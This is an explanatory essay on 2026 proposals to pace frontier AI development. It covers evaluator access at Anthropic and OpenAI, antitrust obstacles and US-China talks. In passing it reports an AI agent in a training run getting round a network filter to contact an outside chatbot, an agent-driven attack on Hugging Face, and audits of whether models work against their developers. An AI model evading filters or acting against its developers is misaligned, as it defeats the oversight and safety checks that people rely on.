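On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune reported, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Signing did not commit anyone to a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the request, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for later coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

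Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what could go wrong. Within six to 12 months, he warned, more capable agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

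1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while continuing to keep advanced chips from China.

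Amodei put the evaluators first because he expects companies to coordinate more easily once someone can confirm what each of them is doing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours and promised to let evaluators in on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". But he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anyone could check whether a company was holding capabilities back, but doing so would not prevent recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside the company before any release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also endorsed a variation of the proposal, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

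Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that in mid-September he implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example suggests that he would let each company decide for itself whether to slow down, which would require no verification.

At the end of September, all five companies signed a White House accord that includes independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

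| Developer | Position on slowing down | Condition or limit | What outsiders may check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants a legal speed limit, and in June expected to join a joint pause | Other frontier developers verifiably stop too | METR has access like that of Anthropic's risk staff; other evaluators see less |
| OpenAI | Agrees that the frontier needs pacing | No precise condition | Four assessors work on selected questions |
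| Google | Hassabis backed a version of Amodei's plan | No precise condition | Independent evaluations promised under the accord |
| xAI | Musk backed Amodei | Expects research to continue | Independent evaluations promised under the accord |
| Meta | Sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown | Delays its own models when it sees a reason | Independent evaluations promised under the accord |
| Leading Chinese developers | No comparable public pledge had appeared by early December | None stated | Nothing comparable announced |

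### Anthropic's changing conditions

Anthropic has made the most detailed commitments, and has revised them repeatedly. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June the company said it expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. At the end of November, Amodei rejected a pause, but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed it could not build AI safely.

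Anthropic's February and June positions are fairly consistent, since in both cases it did not want to stop while a close rival continued. Good verification would remove that objection. But Amodei also opposes a pause because he expects great benefits from AI and thinks developers can build it safely, and neither reason depends on what rivals do.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz interprets Amodei's worry about authoritarian states as a worry that China might not join an American pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone, and presumes the answer is no. If he is right, Anthropic might refuse to join a halt even if inspectors could verify it perfectly. It could still accept verified limits on the speed of AI development, which Amodei now wants Congress to impose.

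### What evaluators are allowed to see

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can insist that narrowly defined kinds of information be removed. METR may then object publicly, without revealing what was removed.

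METR could probably find out whether Anthropic had stopped training, because many people would know about a large run, and UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as openly as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. The answer would also be easy to publish. METR had to leave out much of its evidence on how fast Anthropic's research was moving, but it could report that no large run was under way without revealing trade secrets.

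Most of Anthropic's outside evaluators have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the top one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. As Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. They will see selected models, training data and monitoring systems,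 and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Many safety researchers told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

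The rules on interviews would matter most if Apollo ever had to check a pause. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee reporting a forbidden training run would therefore be reporting it to the company running it. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would at least be a warning sign. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

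Anthropic compares its arrangement with the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But those inspectors work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also alleges personal and financial ties between Anthropic and its evaluators. It reports that METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. It adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture, which owns another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that the evaluators' findings are wrong, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But the Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept findings from such evaluators as proof that an American company had stopped.

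### What stopped in 2026, and who could tell

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. By its own account, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got round a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then promised to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

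Outsiders mostly had to take OpenAI's word for this. Customers were still using its existing models, and reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so outsiders could have learned little from satellite images or power records. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published reports on the Hugging Face attack, but they investigated what the agents had done, not whether training had stopped. OpenAI signed its agreements with the embedded assessors in November, too late for them to watch either pause begin.

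Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November it announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks, which moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal.

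Anyone can see whether Anthropic releases a new model. METR's team could probably confirm that pretraining has not begun, though it did not appear to have published anything on this by early December. The length of the delay is harder to verify, because an outsider would need evidence that Anthropic had intended to start in November. Inspectors checking a joint pause would only need to know whether a training run was taking place.

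Anthropic's new rule requires it to wait 14 days before using a frontier model to improve future ones, but exempts safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The effect would depend on how quickly new models were being built. Suppose building each generation requires using the previous one and takes 120 days. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 percent, and a 60-day wait would lengthen it by 50 percent. For a 30-day cycle, the increases would be about 47 percent and 200 percent. These are upper limits, since people and older models would keep working during the wait. To enforce the rule, evaluators would need records of which model did which work, and would again have to separate safety research from other work.

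### What it costs to slow down

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, so the same delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of it.

Google did not slow down with Anthropic. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Nobody had agreed on a limit, so Google broke no promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no laboratory thinks it can risk slowing down first, and Google's releases illustrate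 why.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and was worth $2 trillion by the end of that day, though its valuation later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Eleven days after the listing, it announced what Amodei called "costly delays". The company had expected to tell investors about more than $30 trillion of potential revenue, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Shareholders who bought on that expectation have reason to object to a long pause. Anthropic has some protection as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. Its decision to announce the delays so soon after listing is modest evidence that it will accept some commercial cost.

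A stock-market listing could also make a company's promise to pause slightly easier to trust, because a listed company that falsely told investors it had stopped training could face prosecution or lawsuits for fraud. This would help with American companies but do little against a secret project run by a state.

Staff mostly push the other way. By August the July letter had more than 1,200 signatures. That is a lot compared with the 5,000 or so technical staff whom Scher and colleagues think the leading companies employ, although some signers may not be technical. Amodei claims that recruits can change how rivals behave. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates only praise these practices to fit in. But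 employees have more influence over evaluators and safety budgets than over a halt, which might put some of them out of work.

### The law against agreeing to stop

An American company may delay a model on its own, but if several companies agree to delay theirs, a court might treat them as a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts agreements between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement on the pace of development could look like a plan to restrict output or slow innovation.

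According to the firm, an existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection. The law helps companies do research together, but under a pause they would agree to do less research. Amodei has therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let laboratories discuss joint limits.

Verification could also create antitrust problems. To check each other, companies would want to know how many chips their rivals had, what they were training and when they planned to release it. They could easily use that information to avoid competing. The risk would be smaller if an independent inspector saw all of it and told each company only whether its rivals had broken the rules.

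A law that ordered every frontier company to stop would avoid most of this, since the companies would not be agreeing to anything. But Holland & Knight also warns of possible problems with directors' duties to shareholders, liability and export controls. These are good reasons for companies to want clear rules from Congress but weaker reasons to do nothing, because each company can still slow down alone and let evaluators confirm it.

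### The charge that leaders want to lock in their lead

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because start-ups could not afford to comply with heavy regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the largest laboratories would write the rules and then keep competitors out. He also complains that Amodei offers many ideas for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the leading company to set the pace for everyone.

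Ojha replies in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. The American Conservative itself notes that in 2023 he asked the Senate for a testing and auditing system. This is fairly good evidence that he did not invent his concerns to protect Anthropic's position. But a rule can protect the leading companies even if the people who proposed it were sincere.

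Whether a pause would protect the leading companies depends on its design. A rule that applies only above a high threshold would not affect a start-up until it got close to the frontier. A freeze on further progress would let smaller companies catch up, which a leading company would not want. An expensive licence to train large models would protect the incumbents much more. Amodei's latest proposals include mandatory tests and regulators who could block both releases and internal training, so their effect on competition would depend heavily on the cost of passing those tests.

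Some critics think Anthropic's CEO is asking for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that after the CEO's November essay, Representative Greg Casar promoted a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Companies that would accept a few months' delay between models would probably resist a permanent ban, because they have much more to lose from it.

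### What Washington has agreed to

President Trump has ruled out slowing AI development. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to "open it up" to China, which an inspection agreement would require.

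He estimates a longer lead than Amodei and the AI Futures Project do. If he is right, the United States could pause for several months with little danger of falling behind. Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going, because he sees limits as a Chinese attempt to stop the country that is ahead.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (the five already discussed and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. OpenAI presented its November assessors as a way of keeping its promise under the accord. The accord may have led to some real checking of safety practices, but it sets no limit on training for anyone to verify.

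The government can act more forcefully. Fortune reports that earlier in the year, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases are evidence that Washington can stop companies from offering a finished model, which is easy to check from outside. Stopping the next training run would require inspectors or people inside the company.

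Amodei also supports three bills on China, including the Chip Security bill, which would require location checks on exported chips. The bill's supporters want to keep chips out of China, but Congress could end up paying for a tool that a pause would need.

Some people in the American debate over talks with China object to verification itself. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the think tank R Street, argues that negotiators should avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs", because these could hold the United States back while China carried on. It prefers open-ended dialogue and cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which it values for crisis communication rather than for producing treaties. The hotline was indeed meant for crises, but the two governments signed the partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after agreeing to set it up in June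 1963, so having a communication channel did not keep them from making a treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) believe that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The legal systems do differ, and that makes an agreement based on trust a bad deal for the United States. It is also a good reason to use inspectors, who would look for chips and training runs regardless of what Chinese courts did.

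### What Beijing has agreed to

China has repeatedly refused to join the United States and Russia in a new nuclear agreement, arguing that its forces are nowhere near the same level, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). A freeze would have kept China behind. China is also behind in AI compute, so it might object to a pause for the same reason. But it might want one if it expected the American lead to grow. Public statements do not make clear which view its leaders hold.

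Even if the Chinese government were willing to pause, it would have to decide who was in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight ministries and other bodies with a stake in AI safety, as well as newer technical networks, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Authority is also unsettled in the United States, where an executive order of June 2026 began to create a classified process for evaluating cyber risks, but taking part is voluntary and several agencies want to control it. The Asia Society therefore expects one or two years of talks to produce several layers of smaller arrangements, not a single treaty. Inspectors would need someone on each side who could grant them access and speak for the government, so any pause option requires setting up institutions with that authority.

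The two countries have made some progress. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then none for about two years. At the September summit they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Each government would choose what to report, and without inspections the other would have to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the report was complete. But the superpowers' missile treaties also depended on regular notifications, and a working channel could later carry similar ones about AI.

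Relations had worsened by the time Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the meeting ended without a major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s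 best option to contain chip row*.

The military promise limits how countries use AI, and Vaynman and Volpe thought this kind of limit might be easier to agree on than a limit on the technology. The promise would be very hard to verify, because an outsider watching a drone strike cannot tell whether an officer or a program approved it. Neither government announced a way to verify the promise, and it would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

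### Would it take a disaster?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China will not sign an AI treaty if things continue as they are. In 2024 the brothers had published the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it.

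Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting, and the Senate rejected the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1999. A president can also make agreements without that vote. Nixon submitted the 1972 interim limits on missiles to Congress as an ordinary agreement that needed only simple majorities, and Obama did not submit the 2015 Iran deal for ratification. Such deals are quicker to make but easier to abandon, and Trump left the Iran deal in 2018. This matters for a pause because each side has to expect the other to keep its promise under the next president, and Trump has about two years left in office.

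The brothers expect a different route, in which an AI system eventually causes a disaster with a large death toll. Their example is a month-long power outage that affects 93 million people and kills two million. Trump would then deal directly with Xi and would need to be sure that China had stopped. Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify this confidently does not exist today, so the brothers want the United States to prepare enforcement tools in advance.

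Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* is more hopeful about the effect of a shock, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis, which helped bring about the 1963 test ban. It suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model may have had a similar but milder effect by putting AI safety back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also saw an opening for talks after the year's rogue AI incidents. It urged both governments to discuss how people might lose control of AI, though it told readers not to expect a treaty.

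The attack on Hugging Face is a partial test of this view, because it frightened people but killed no one. Within about ten weeks of hearing about it, American companies had promised to admit evaluators, six of them had signed the White House accord, and the United States and China had agreed on the incident channel, but none of these steps limited training. A deadly incident would presumably have a stronger effect, but it might also lead each government to blame the other, or to want more powerful AI for its own defence.

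The history of the test ban supports the Harris brothers' advice to prepare early. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty less than ten months after the missile crisis, but even after that shock they could not agree on inspections, so underground tests stayed legal.
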